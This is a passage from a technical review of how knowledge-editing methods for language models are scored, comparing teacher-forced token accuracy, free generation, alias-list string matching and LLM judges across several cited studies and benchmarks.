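(The ROME results are for a corrected version of the method. WISE writes edits into a copy of one weight matrix and decides for each input whether to use the copy.)

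WISE and GRACE score near the top in the usual test, where all six editors are within about 7 percentage points of each other, but they come last in the realistic test. Scores also drop in the realistic test on the older benchmarks, so QAEdit's questions aren't the main reason for the drop. Average reliability across the editors and three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

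To find out which differences mattered, Yang and colleagues changed them separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. Their results can be arranged as a path from the usual test to the realistic one, with each row adding a change to the row above:

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.908 | 0.998 |
| Instruction added | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.838 | 0.412 |
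| Free generation | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.592 | 0.036 |
| LLM judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.482 | 0.003 |
| Natural end of answer | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.108 | 0.000 |

For every editor except GRACE, letting the model finish its answer caused the largest drop, lowering scores by 18 to 37 points. Replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowered the same editors' scores by 8 to 25 points. The size of each drop depends partly on the order in which the changes are made, because an answer that fails after one change can't lower the score further after the next.

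Without the added instruction, the two effects differ even more in size. Switching from teacher forcing to free generation left FT-M at 1.000 and lowered ROME only from 0.985 to 0.967. Removing the length limit then cut FT-M from 1.000 to 0.202 and ROME from 0.954 to 0.478, as judged by the LLM. This fits the equivalence between the strict token score and greedy generation. On the exact prompt used for the edit, the model nearly always gets every token of the answer right, so teacher forcing masks few errors. The length limit has a larger effect because it excludes whatever the model would write after the answer.

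Yang and colleagues found that unwanted continuations could be repetitive, irrelevant or false. After an edit about the first Nobel Prize in physics, the model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. In another case, it gave the target, "Mary Kom", and then described her as a boxer who qualified for the Olympics, which was irrelevant to the question. In a third, it wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

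These failures aren't equally serious. The judge is instructed to mark a repeated answer as incorrect, although a person who read Röntgen's name several times would still learn who won the prize. The 38.5% therefore measures how often the model gives a clean, usable reply. The share of edits that made the model give the right name at all is probably higher, but the researchers don't report how often each kind of continuation occurred, so we can't tell by how much.

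GRACE probably failed because the added instruction moved many questions too far from its stored examples for the edit to apply. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong text after a correct answer, but GRACE's score had already dropped to 0.036 before they removed the length limit.

All these figures are for one edit at a time. After 1,000 edits in sequence, reliability on QAEdit in the realistic test averaged only about 9% across the editors and models. The study didn't include editors that put the new fact in the prompt.

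### Inflated scores and rejected aliases

Inflation and alias rejection are separate errors. If the reference answer is "United States", a token score is too high when it gives "United Kingdom" half credit and too low when it gives "USA" none. The results on QAEdit mainly concern inflation.

Yang and colleagues compared token matching with an LLM judge in ten cases, cutting the text to the length of the reference for both. The judge's score was lower in nine cases and equal in one. In those nine, token matching must have given more unearned partial credit than it withheld from correct aliases, but it may still have rejected some aliases. Suppose that a model answers 100 citizenship questions whose reference answer is "United States". It writes "United States" 70 times, "United Kingdom" 20 times and "USA" 10 times. Token matching gives half credit for "United Kingdom" and none for "USA", so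 the score is 70 + 10 + 0, or 80%. A judge that accepts aliases gives 70 + 0 + 10, which is also 80%, even though the two methods score 30 of the answers differently.

The experiment was also unlikely to produce many aliases because it tested reliability, using the same question as the edit. Training had just made the target string a very likely answer to that question. Aliases may be more common when the question is reworded or the answer requires another step of reasoning. Cutting the text also prevented the judge from recognizing some aliases. If the reference is "USA" and the model writes "United States", a one-token limit leaves only "United".

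Correcting the inflation can make alias rejection worse. In the running example, replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowers the score for "USA" from 0.5 to 0. The 0.5 didn't reflect that the alias was correct, since "Portugal" received the same score, but 0 is even further from the score a correct answer should get. An evaluation that uses free generation still needs a separate rule for deciding which names to accept.

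### Token scores in 2026

Researchers have begun to report results from free generation, but they still use token scores as well. Jeong and colleagues cite the finding that teacher forcing overstates success, yet they use it for their main results and report exact match on freely generated text in an appendix. For 500 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, KLOD's outputs matched the target 99.6% of the time, close to its 99.7% token accuracy on all 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit scored 66.6% on exact match and 80.3% on token accuracy. Nearly all CounterFact targets are one token long, so these results provide little evidence about longer names.

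Fang and colleagues avoid teacher forcing but cut the output to the length of the reference, so a model that gives the target and then repeats it indefinitely scores as well as one that stops. They report that HoReN keeps reliability, generality and locality above 89% through 50,000 zsRE edits. This result shows that the edits last, though the full replies may still be unusable.

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report both kinds of score side by side. Their editor, GLIME, combines training on the new fact with training on general examples of good and bad responses. The table compares its reliability with AlphaEdit's after all the edits in each dataset (1,000 for MQuAKE and 743 for zsRE):

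| Model and dataset | AlphaEdit, teacher forcing | GLIME, teacher forcing | AlphaEdit, free generation | GLIME, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, MQuAKE | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.604 | 0.830 |
| Llama 3.1, zsRE | 0.882 | 0.915 | 0.538 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | 0.986 | 0.958 | 0.201 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 0.984 | 0.948 | 0.354 | 0.417 |

With Qwen2.5, on both datasets, AlphaEdit ranks first under teacher forcing, but GLIME ranks first under free generation. Pohl and colleagues warned about this kind of reversal.

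Free generation sometimes gives a higher score than teacher forcing. On reworded MQuAKE questions, GLIME's result for Qwen2.5 was 0.716 with teacher forcing and 0.812 without it. If both tests used greedy decoding and the free-generation score accepted only outputs identical to the reference, that score couldn't be the higher one, because every such output would also have perfect token accuracy. Most likely, the score also accepts the target after other words, as in "the United States" or a full sentence. Teacher forcing counts the first extra word as an error, so it can also understate success.

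AlphaEdit's result of 0.201 may be low for a similar reason. The same edited model scored 0.389 on reworded prompts, although editors normally do best on the prompt they trained on. Jung and colleagues made the edits with unfinished sentences and used full questions as the reworded prompts. The model may have continued some of the unfinished sentences in another way even where it could give the new answer to a full question.

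None of these scores can detect an edit that raises the probability of the target string but not of its aliases, and KLOD's training objective encourages such edits. To protect other facts, it stops raising the target once its probability reaches a threshold, normally 0.85, and penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens, including "USA". With the invented starting values used earlier, keeping those proportions would leave "Portugal" 12 times as likely as "USA", however far "United" rose. Jeong and colleagues didn't measure aliases, and the penalty is only one part of the objective, so a real edit might still raise "USA" somewhat. But a model that kept the proportions, with "United" at 0.85, would write "United States" under greedy decoding and get full marks on every score in this section that compares tokens or text.

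## Matching generated text against a list of accepted names

MQuAKE and RippleEdits store several names for each correct answer and accept any of them. If the list for the United States includes "USA", a model that answers "USA" gets full credit and one that answers "United Kingdom" gets none. Matching against a list still produces errors, which depend on the names in the list, how much text the model writes and how the program searches that text.

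### How the score works

Pohl and colleagues describe the scoring rule that the two benchmarks share:

1. For each test question, the dataset stores the expected answer and its aliases.
2. The edited model continues the prompt for a fixed number of tokens.
3. A program searches the continuation for every name on the list.
4. The model passes if at least one name occurs anywhere in the text.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) limits generated text to 20 tokens for RippleEdits, which is enough for "the United States of America" and a few more words.

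One MQuAKE entry, which closely resembles the running example, changes Fernando Santos's citizenship from Portugal to the United Kingdom. Its accepted names include "United Kingdom", "Britain", "UK" and "G. B." For a RippleEdits entry whose answer is a continent, the accepted names are "Africa", "African continent" and "Ancient Libya".

For a generated text $s$ and a list of names $A$, the score is that of the best name:

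$$\text{match}(s, A) = \max_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ occurs in } s]$$

Pohl and colleagues call this "exact match" because the characters must match exactly. It is looser than the exact match in the previous section, which requires the whole text to equal the reference.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds a second "any of these" rule. Each instance has three wordings of the same multi-hop question, and it counts as correct if the model answers any one of them correctly. (The formal definition requires the output to equal a single answer, so aliases are accepted only when a program applies it.) Allowing three attempts makes it less likely that one missing alias decides the result, but it also makes an accidental match more likely. If each continuation independently had a 2% chance of containing an accepted name by accident, the instance would have about a 6% chance of being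 counted as correct by accident.

The prompts also contain worked examples, such as "Apple Inc." as the developer of iTunes, to show the model the desired format. Because these examples use Wikidata's main names, the model will probably use such names too, so aliases may matter less in this test than in a conversation.

RippleEdits filters its cases before scoring. Cohen and colleagues keep an edit only if the edited model gives the new answer to the basic prompt, and a test question only if the model gave the required answer before the edit. Between 29% and 94% of the questions remained, depending on the model and the subset. If the filter uses the same alias lists as the score, a missing name can remove a case from the benchmark. For example, if an edited model says "the States" and the list lacks that name, the tests about X's new country would be skipped, so the model wouldn't fail them.

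### Alias lists in question answering

Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) had already measured the value of such lists for question answering in *What's in a Name?*. They give the example of a system that named Apple's chief executive as "Tim Cook" when the only accepted answer was "Timothy Donald Cook". They looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of entities, and added all the aliases listed there. For "Sun Life Stadium", they added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Stadium" and three other names.

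Their score takes the best result over the list, as the editing benchmarks do, but the system's whole answer has to equal a listed name after normalization:

$$\text{EM}(s, A) = \max_{a \in A} \text{EM}(s, a)$$

They applied it to Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. People wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. The last column gives the result of a manual check of 50 answers per dataset that only the longer list accepted.

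| Dataset | Accepted answers per question | Score with original answers | Score with aliases | New acceptances judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9% | 36.4% | 48 of 50 |
| TriviaQA | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9% | 54.7% | 50 of 50 |
| SQuAD | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9% | 19.6% | 47 of 50 |

TriviaQA gained the most, probably because 93% of its answers are entities. This gain came from using the Wikipedia aliases that the dataset's creators had already collected. With Freebase aliases, the gain was about half as large (from 49.3% to 51.8%), so the size of the effect depends on the alias database as well as the model.

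Nearly all the newly accepted answers were correct, but the lists probably still missed many good ones. Si and colleagues cite a 2020 competition in which human annotators rated almost a third of the answers that didn't match the reference as definitely or possibly correct. Adding aliases led to the acceptance of only about 2% of the previously rejected answers on Natural Questions and 10% on TriviaQA. The gap is large, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the competition involved other systems and a generous standard.

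The lists were less successful when used to find training material. The researchers looked for passages that contained an accepted name anywhere, the same check that MQuAKE and RippleEdits apply to a model's output. They then reviewed 50 passages per dataset that matched only an alias. Of these, 48 were correct for Natural Questions, 41 for TriviaQA and 31 for SQuAD.

One SQuAD question asked how many phyla a study had reclassified. The answer was 3, and the program found its alias "III" in "APG III system", the name of a plant classification. Another asked for Everton football club's nickname, and the program accepted "Everton F. C." as an alias of "the people's club". Accidental matches are more likely in a passage than in 20 tokens of output. Still, the contrast on SQuAD (47 of 50 for whole answers, 31 of 50 for names found in a text) suggests that searching inside a text causes more false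 matches than the aliases themselves.

### The same edits under three scores

Pohl and colleagues tested how much the choice of score affects a comparison of editors. They drew 2,048 examples at random from each of four datasets and edited two models, GPT-J and the smaller GPT2-XL, with 16 edits at a time. They compared four editors:

- MEMIT changes the weights in several layers.
- LoRA fine-tunes small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone.
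- The in-context editor puts all 16 edits in the prompt.
- The context-retriever puts in only the four edits most similar to the question.

Each dataset has its own customary score: token accuracy for zsRE, the likelihood comparison for CounterFact, and matching in generated text for the other two. Pohl and colleagues applied every score that a dataset allowed, with 20 generated tokens for the matching. These are the results for GPT-J:

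| Dataset | Score | Context-retriever | In-context | MEMIT | LoRA | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Token accuracy | 0.735 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.278 |
| zsRE | Generation | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.629 | 0.653 | 0.066 |
| CounterFact | Token accuracy | 0.365 | 0.391 | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.095 |
| CounterFact | Likelihood | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.614 |
| CounterFact | Generation | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.200 |
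| MQuAKE | Token accuracy | 0.330 | 0.345 | 0.211 | 0.300 | 0.204 |
| MQuAKE | Generation | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| RippleEdits | Token accuracy | 0.621 | 0.626 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.353 |
| RippleEdits | Generation | 0.500 | 0.478 | 0.475 | 0.537 | 0.543 |

On CounterFact, MEMIT ranks first by likelihood (0.866) and last by token accuracy (0.312). It scores 0.462 by generation, below both editors that use the prompt. The paper's text describes MEMIT as the worst by generation too, but its tables put LoRA slightly lower on both models. MEMIT seems good at making the new answer more probable than the old one, which is enough for the likelihood comparison even when the model writes neither answer.

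The scores mix different kinds of question, including some whose answer should stay the same after an edit. This is why an unedited model can reach 0.614 on CounterFact and beats all four editors on RippleEdits when scored on generated text. By design, the unedited model correctly answers all of RippleEdits' questions about forgetting.

Partial credit also obscures what the editors achieve on MQuAKE. MEMIT's token accuracy is barely higher than the unedited model's (0.211 against 0.204), but its generation score is three times as high (0.153 against 0.050). The two prompt-based editors also rank in opposite order on the two scores, and the hand-rated examples suggest that wrongly accepted answers may explain the context-retriever's lead.

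The researchers repeated the tests with batches of between 1 and 2,048 edits. With GPT-J, MEMIT led on CounterFact at every batch size, though this lead was always measured by comparing likelihoods. The in-context editor's zsRE score fell from 0.764 with 16 edits to 0.502 with 2,048, which were too many to fit in the prompt. MEMIT also did the least damage to the models' general language ability, an advantage that none of the three scores measures.

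### How often string matching is wrong

Longer outputs give a model more room to reach its answer, but also to mention an accepted name for some other reason. To see which effect is larger, Pohl and colleagues had the edited models write 64 tokens and then rated the answers to 200 examples by hand. The raters saw the prompt, the accepted names and the output, and decided whether the first answer in the output was correct.

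Of the 200 examples, 150 were "late successes", in which an accepted name first appeared in the second half of at least one editor's output. The other 50 came from the remaining cases, where every editor's output either contained an accepted name in its first half or never contained one.

String matching seldom rejected a correct answer once the model had written at least 10 tokens. Beyond about 30 tokens, it accepted wrong answers more often, especially for the context-retriever. The researchers suspected that this editor produced more varied text, which therefore included more accepted names by chance. Its text was more varied on most datasets but not on MQuAKE, where string matching also accepted more of its wrong answers, and the researchers left the cause open.

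One of the worked examples given to the raters suggests a possible mechanism. The prompt is "Running Mates premieres on" and the expected answer is "CBS". GPT2-XL answers "HBO", then lists unrelated claims, such as that Tamil is an official language in Northwest Territories, and finally writes that Running Mates debuted on CBS. The unrelated claims look like other edits copied from the prompt. A prompt-based editor puts the target string in the prompt, so a model that keeps copying will eventually write it, whatever it answered first.

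#### Rome and lithium

A typical wrong acceptance comes from the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", for which the expected answer is "Rome". The model continues with "the Italian Parliament for over 30 years" and several sentences about the politician's offices, then adds that he was born in Rome. The program accepts the output because it finds the name in the statement about his birthplace. The Italian Parliament does sit in Rome, so the first answer is close, but the program doesn't use that fact. It would also accept text stating that De Gasperi worked in Paris and was born in Rome.

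In the other case, the question is "what is the main mineral in lithium batteries?" and the accepted answer is "lithium", in lower case. The model's answer starts with "Lithium", which is correct but doesn't match because of the capital letter. The program accepts the answer only because "lithium salts" appears two sentences in. That mention is the 22nd word, so the answer would have failed under RippleEdits' limit of 20 tokens. A model that repeated the question would have passed, since the question contains "lithium".

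#### Comparison with two LLM judges

Pohl and colleagues also asked two language models to judge the rated outputs, cut to 24 tokens. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human raters:

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | String matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.625 | 0.903 | 0.882 |
| CounterFact | 0.647 | 0.955 | 0.917 |
| MQuAKE | 0.654 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| RippleEdits | 0.757 | 0.903 | 0.896 |

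The smaller judge was far worse than a plain text search, while the larger one was slightly better on three datasets and equal on MQuAKE. The decimals are consistent with a total of 600 rated outputs, three for each example. If so, Qwen's total advantage would be about ten outputs.

The researchers call LLM judges promising, particularly for longer texts, but the comparison hardly tests them on such texts. It uses 24-token outputs, which end before the late matches that define most of the sample. String matching is therefore credited with rejecting outputs that it would have accepted at 64 tokens.

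Late successes make up three quarters of the sample but only a small part of the datasets, so the raw error rates don't apply to a whole benchmark, though the paper also gives rates weighted by the true proportions. The paper reports no measure of agreement between raters. GPT-J and GPT2-XL are old, small models without instruction training, and they tend to keep writing after they answer. A current chat model might stop after one sentence, or it might write a paragraph of background that names several countries.

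The low rate of wrong rejections is also weaker evidence about aliases than it seems. CounterFact and zsRE supply a single name per answer, and many of their answers, such as "Rome" or "CBS", have one dominant name. The rate could be quite different for answers with several common names, such as the United States.

### Missing, ambiguous and outdated names

Generated text matches only if it contains a listed name. The printed list for the United Kingdom, which may be incomplete, includes "UK" and "G. B." but nothing that would match "U.K." or "GB". "Great Britain" matches only because it contains "Britain". Cohen and colleagues warn that Wikidata can be incomplete or outdated. A subject with few editors will probably have fewer aliases than a large country.

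A damaged entry has the same effect as a missing one. In the appendix by Pohl and colleagues, Fernando Santos appears as "Fer-do Santos" and Emmerson Mnangagwa, the president of Zimbabwe, as "Emmerson M-gagwa". In both names a hyphen replaces the letters "nan", probably because some software treated them as its code for a missing number. The damage may be confined to the printed examples. If it also affected the lists used for scoring, no correct spelling of Mnangagwa's name would match.

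Other names on the list can mean something else. "America" is a common name for the United States but is also part of "South America" and "Latin America". "Ancient Libya" is an old name for Africa that few readers would understand today. The names that Si and colleagues found for Sun Life Stadium all refer to the same building, but at most one is the right answer to what it was called in a particular year.

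*AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that takes its edits from running text, correctly counts "the USA" as a failure for the prompt "Nova premieres on". The target was "History", the television network, and "the USA" isn't another name for it. Without the prompt, the prediction could be mistaken for a rejected alias.

Wu and colleagues blame the edit. They had used ChatGPT to extract facts from a paragraph, and the relevant fact was only that Nova premiered on "the network in 1974". They don't say how they compared predictions with targets, but "History" would be a poor string to search for, because it also appears in any sentence that opens with "History shows" and, if the search ignores capitals, in "the history of science".

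### Numbers and dates

An entity has a limited number of names in common use, but a quantity can take almost any number of forms. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *IfQA*, a dataset of questions about imagined situations, had to decide how far to go. For entities, they added the title of the matching Wikipedia page to the names in the source passage. For numbers, they accepted both "5" and "five". They gave up on listing every version of "5 billion", which one could also write as "5,000 million" or "5,000,000 thousand", and kept to the unit used in the passage. For dates, they added one further format, as in "May 18, 2022". (They attribute it to the ISO 8601 standard, which would actually give 2022-05-18.)

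In the zsRE data used for editing, a correct answer can fail because its wording differs from the expected answer. The expected answer to one question is "16 August 1975", so a model that wrote "August 16, 1975" would fail. For a question about an actress's age, the expected answer is "age 44", so "44 years old" would also fail.

A program can avoid the endless list by converting both answers to values before comparing them. "5 billion" and "5,000 million" then become the same number, and the two August dates become the same day. But the program has to guess when the text is ambiguous, such as "3/4/1975", which is in March for American readers and April for British ones. Conversion also removes distinctions that a plain comparison would keep. A converter that reads Roman numerals would turn "III" into 3 and repeat the mistake with the plant classification.

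### Remedies and the errors they cause

Case folding, which ignores the difference between capital and small letters, would fix the lithium example. Pohl and colleagues decided against it because they expected more "false negatives". They presumably meant false positives, since a search that ignores case accepts everything a case-sensitive one does, and sometimes more.

The extra matches come mostly from short names. In lowercase, "US" occurs in "Austria", "Russia" and "Belarus", "UK" occurs in "Ukraine", and "USA" occurs in "Jerusalem" and "thousand". Accepting a name only as a separate word removes these matches, but "US" still matches the pronoun "us".

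The outputs below are invented completions of the prompt "X is a citizen of". The accepted names are "United States", "USA", "US", "U.S." and "America". The last column uses a standard word-boundary test.

| Output | Correct? | Plain search | Ignoring case | Ignoring case, whole words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the USA | Yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| the united states | Yes | rejects | accepts | accepts |
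| the States | Yes | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| the U.S. since 2010 | Yes | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| the United Kingdom | No | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Austria | No | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Portugal. He told us so himself | No | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Brazil, in South America | No | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The usual test wrongly rejects "the U.S. since 2010" because it looks for a change between a letter or digit and some other character, and the last full stop of "U.S." is followed by a space. Checking that no letter or digit touches the name fixes this. Making the match case-sensitive for abbreviations but not for longer names would avoid accepting the pronoun "us", but it would also reject "usa".

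Whole-word matching can also reject a correct answer that the plain search accepts by luck. In another of the raters' worked examples, the question is whether Julius Hoffman is still alive, and the accepted answer is "no". The model writes a confused news report in which Hoffman "was found dead", which the example counts as correct. The report never uses the word "no", but it breaks off after "The cause of death has not", and the plain search finds "no" inside "not". A whole-word search would reject this answer. It would also reject "American" as an answer to a question about X's nationality, which the plain search accepts because it contains "America".

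The remaining remedy is to search only the first answer, for example by cutting the text at the first full stop or line break. That removes the birthplace from the De Gasperi answer, the late "CBS" after "HBO" and the pronoun after "Portugal". It makes the lithium result worse unless the search also ignores capitalization, because it discards the later mention that matched. It also shortens "the U.S. since 2010" to "the U", and it marks an answer wrong if a sentence of background comes before the country's name. A search for fixed strings can't reliably find the first answer, because doing so takes some understanding of the text.

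## Language models as judges of equivalent answers

To use a language model as a judge, an evaluator gives it the question, the reference answer, the edited model's output and instructions for comparing them. The judge then generates a verdict. It can accept a name that is missing from an alias list and identify which words in the output are the answer.

Suppose the question is which country X is a citizen of, the reference answer is "United States", and the output is "the States". Every string search in the previous section rejected this output because "the States" was not on the list of accepted names. A language model judge can accept it without anyone adding the name to a list, because its training text often used "the States" for the country. The judge also processes the output together with the question, so it can reject "Brazil, in South America" even though "America" is an accepted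 name.

A judge model generates its verdict as text. If the instructions ask for "A" when the answer is correct and "B" when it isn't, the scoring program records whichever letter the judge produces. The verdict therefore depends on the wording of the instructions and on what the judge has learned. It also applies only to the written answer, and Gu and colleagues found that an edited model can write the new answer yet fail to choose it from a list.

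### The EtCon prompt

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, publish a complete judge prompt for knowledge editing. EtCon is an editing method that first fine-tunes a few layers on the new fact and then uses reinforcement learning to reward complete answers that state it. The edited model reasons step by step and stops by itself, and GPT-4.1 grades the whole output in four steps:

1. Extract one candidate answer. If the output has answer tags or similar markers, use the last one. Otherwise, use the concluding statement.
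2. Normalize the candidate and the reference by ignoring case, outer spaces and differences of format.
3. Decide whether the two mean the same. The candidate must contain all the key information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it.
4. Return only "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect.

The second step lists "USA" and "United States" as equivalent, alongside "20" and "twenty", in an instruction about numbers, dates and units. The prompt gives no other pair of names, so whether the judge accepts "America" depends on how it applies the general rule about meaning.

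Four graded examples follow, all for the question of what the capital of the United Kingdom is:

| Predicted answer | Required grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "London" in the answer tags | Correct | It matches the reference |
| "the United States" in the answer tags | Incorrect | It is the wrong answer |
| "London" and "Paris" in the same tags | Incorrect | It offers more than one answer |
| "London" in the tags, followed by a statement that this is not correct | Incorrect | It contradicts itself |

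The last example conflicts with the first step. Extracting the content of the last marker gives "London", which matches the reference, but in the example, the judge must also consider the denial that follows the marker. None of the examples involves an alias.

Two outputs from EtCon's own experiments resemble the running example closely. The edit changes the citizenship of the football manager Fernando Santos from Portugal to the United States. In one output, the model reasons its way to Portugal, writes "United States of America" as its answer and then adds a correction inside the answer tags that he is Portuguese. In the other, it answers "United States of America, Portugal". Li and colleagues label both incorrect, whereas a search for "United States" would accept both. (People can hold two citizenships, so the second answer isn't strictly a contradiction, but the edit was meant to replace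 Portugal.)

These outputs came from models trained without one part of the reward. Without the consistency part, models learned to contradict themselves, and reliability on CounterFact fell from 67.1% to 51.6%. Without the part that discourages extra text, they learned to list several answers, and reliability fell to 56.1%. With a more lenient judge, the scores could have fallen much less.

The accuracy reward uses normalized string matching instead of a judge. If the program applies the match as described, "USA" gets no reward when the target is "United States", so training discourages such aliases even though the judge would accept them during evaluation.

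### An alias list or a graded score

A judge can also receive a list of accepted names. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list to study question answering with retrieved text, not knowledge editing. The prompt tells the judge to accept aliases, abbreviations and different date formats, including names that aren't on the list, and to reject related entities, partial overlaps, and broader or narrower answers. For example, if the reference is "United States", "North America" would be too broad and "Texas" too narrow.

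The judge labels each answer "equivalent", "not equivalent", "ambiguous" or "invalid", but the last two count as incorrect, so the score is still pass or fail. The main judge also rarely used those two labels, marking eight of 25,870 first-draft answers invalid and none ambiguous, while a human annotator was unsure about 14 of 960 answers. Having the judge record the alias it matched may be more useful. Researchers could then review answers that passed without a listed match and add the acceptable names to the list.

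Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, use a graded score instead. They ask edited models multi-hop questions in an ordinary chat format, and a judge rates from 0 to 5 how well each answer reasons from the new fact. The judge must write a short rationale before the score and choose the lower score when uncertain. An answer gets 3 if it mixes the old and new facts, and 0 if it relies on the old fact or states the new fact and then retracts it.

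| | Li and colleagues | Kashani Motlagh and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Reference | One answer | A list of names | The new fact, with the old one for contrast |
| Verdict | Correct or incorrect | Four labels, one of which passes | 0 to 5 |
| Partly correct answer | Incorrect | Incorrect | Usually 2 to 4 |
| Agreement with human raters | None reported | 93.2% on drafts, 91.6% on revisions | Correlation of 0.88 on 100 outputs |

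Under the graded score, an answer unrelated to either fact gets 1, so an edited model can score higher for an irrelevant reply than for repeating its old answer. The average can also make answers look partly right when most got either the top score or zero. ROME averaged 65.8 out of 100 on Qwen3.5-9B, with 56.7% of answers getting the top score and 24.2% getting zero.

The rubric has no rule about aliases, and most of its questions have answers other than the edited one. For example, after an edit that moves a German railway station to Switzerland, the question is which languages are official in the station's country. The 0.88 correlation therefore supports the judge's assessment of reasoning, but it is little evidence of whether the judge recognizes another name for Switzerland.

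### How judges compare with exact match and F1

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested judges on extractive question answering, where the answer is normally a phrase from a supplied passage. They collected answers from eight models to 4,193 questions drawn from four datasets. For the comparison with people, two of the researchers rated 1,288 answers to 161 questions, with one rater per answer. These are the average correlations with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

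| Scoring method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Word-overlap F1, counted as correct from 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

Changing the F1 threshold raised its correlation to 0.45 at most. As in the comparison by Pohl and colleagues, the smallest judge did worst.

Using a judge can greatly change a model's score. On DROP, a dataset that requires calculations with numbers from a passage, Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.2% by exact match and 83.3% when the Qwen judge reviewed the answers that exact match had rejected. Many of the rejected answers were numbers with something added, such as "93.5%" where the reference was "93.5".

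The figure of 0.22 probably makes exact match look worse than it is. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the human-rated sample matched the reference exactly, although 61% of its answers did on one of the four datasets. A random sample would almost certainly have included some matches, so this one seems to over-represent answers that exact match rejects. The judges still have a large advantage on those answers, which are the ones where an alias rule matters.

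Ho and colleagues also compared having a judge grade every answer with having it grade only the answers that exact match had rejected. The scores were nearly the same, and the second method needs fewer calls to the judge.

### When the reference is deliberately false

The result from question answering applies better to edits that correct a mistake, such as those in QAEdit, than to edits in CounterFact, where the references are deliberately false. If a judge model already associates X with Portugal, it has to accept "USA" based on a reference that conflicts with that association. It could wrongly reject "USA" or accept "Portugal".

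The extractive study can't show how often either happens. Ho and colleagues removed questions with an incorrect reference from the human-rated sample, which cut it from 200 questions to 161. That makes sense for question answering, but it removes the cases most similar to a counterfactual edit. Their judge could also accept a "valid alternative" to the reference. In editing, this wording might lead the judge to accept the old answer, because it is the true answer to the question.

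Under the EtCon prompt, the judge must reject an answer that is factually wrong or contradicts the reference. A judge that applied the first condition literally would reject every successful counterfactual edit, because the new answer is false by design.

GPT-4.1 evidently didn't apply the rule that literally, because it passed 67.1% of EtCon's CounterFact edits to Llama 3. It also seems to have accepted few old answers. Unedited models usually give the old, true answer to CounterFact questions, yet they scored only 0.6% (Llama 3) and 1.0% (Qwen2.5). This is indirect evidence that the judge mostly followed the reference, but we can't tell from the scores how many correct answers it rejected. Li and colleagues report no human ratings that could settle this.

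### Answers that judges get wrong

Judges can be too lenient when an answer contains more or less information than the reference. In the extractive study, the Qwen judge's correlation with the human raters was 0.90 for numbers but only 0.35 for occupations. For example, the judge accepted an answer that listed actor, screenwriter, director, producer and singer when the reference was "actor", and it accepted "hip hop artist" when the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician". The raters rejected both answers.

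Only 72 of the rated answers were occupations, and an incomplete list isn't quite the same as a broader entity. But the examples suggest that a judge could accept "North America" for "United States" unless the prompt rules it out. The correlation for places, a category that includes countries, was 0.77, lower than for any other type except occupations.

The evidence on long answers is mixed. The judge and the human rater both accepted a rambling answer that first said the date wasn't in the passage and then correctly inferred it. Two of the eight models almost never matched the reference exactly on DROP, probably because they wrote sentences instead of short answers. The Qwen judge's correlation with the raters was about average for one of these models (0.85) and the lowest of all for the other (0.72). The models differ in more than the length of their answers, so a better test would add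 the same neutral background to a set of short answers and count how many verdicts change.

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues told their models to return a short answer instead of a sentence, so the 93.2% agreement in their human check doesn't apply directly to a judge that reads a page of reasoning.

The prompt affects some judges more than others. Ho and colleagues tried five versions and concluded that the choice had little effect. For Qwen, the correlation ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 and was highest when the prompt left out the source passage. For Mistral 7B, it ranged from 0.65 with six worked examples to 0.80 with none, a larger change than they got by replacing Mistral with Llama 3.3 70B under the original prompt.

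Changing the judge model can shift scores even when the prompt stays the same. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B grade the same answers as their main judge. The two agreed on about 96.5% of verdicts, but GPT-OSS-120B accepted 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points fewer answers. A gap of that size between editing methods evaluated in different papers could come from the papers using different judges. Updating a judge model could cause a similar shift, but this comparison didn't test that.

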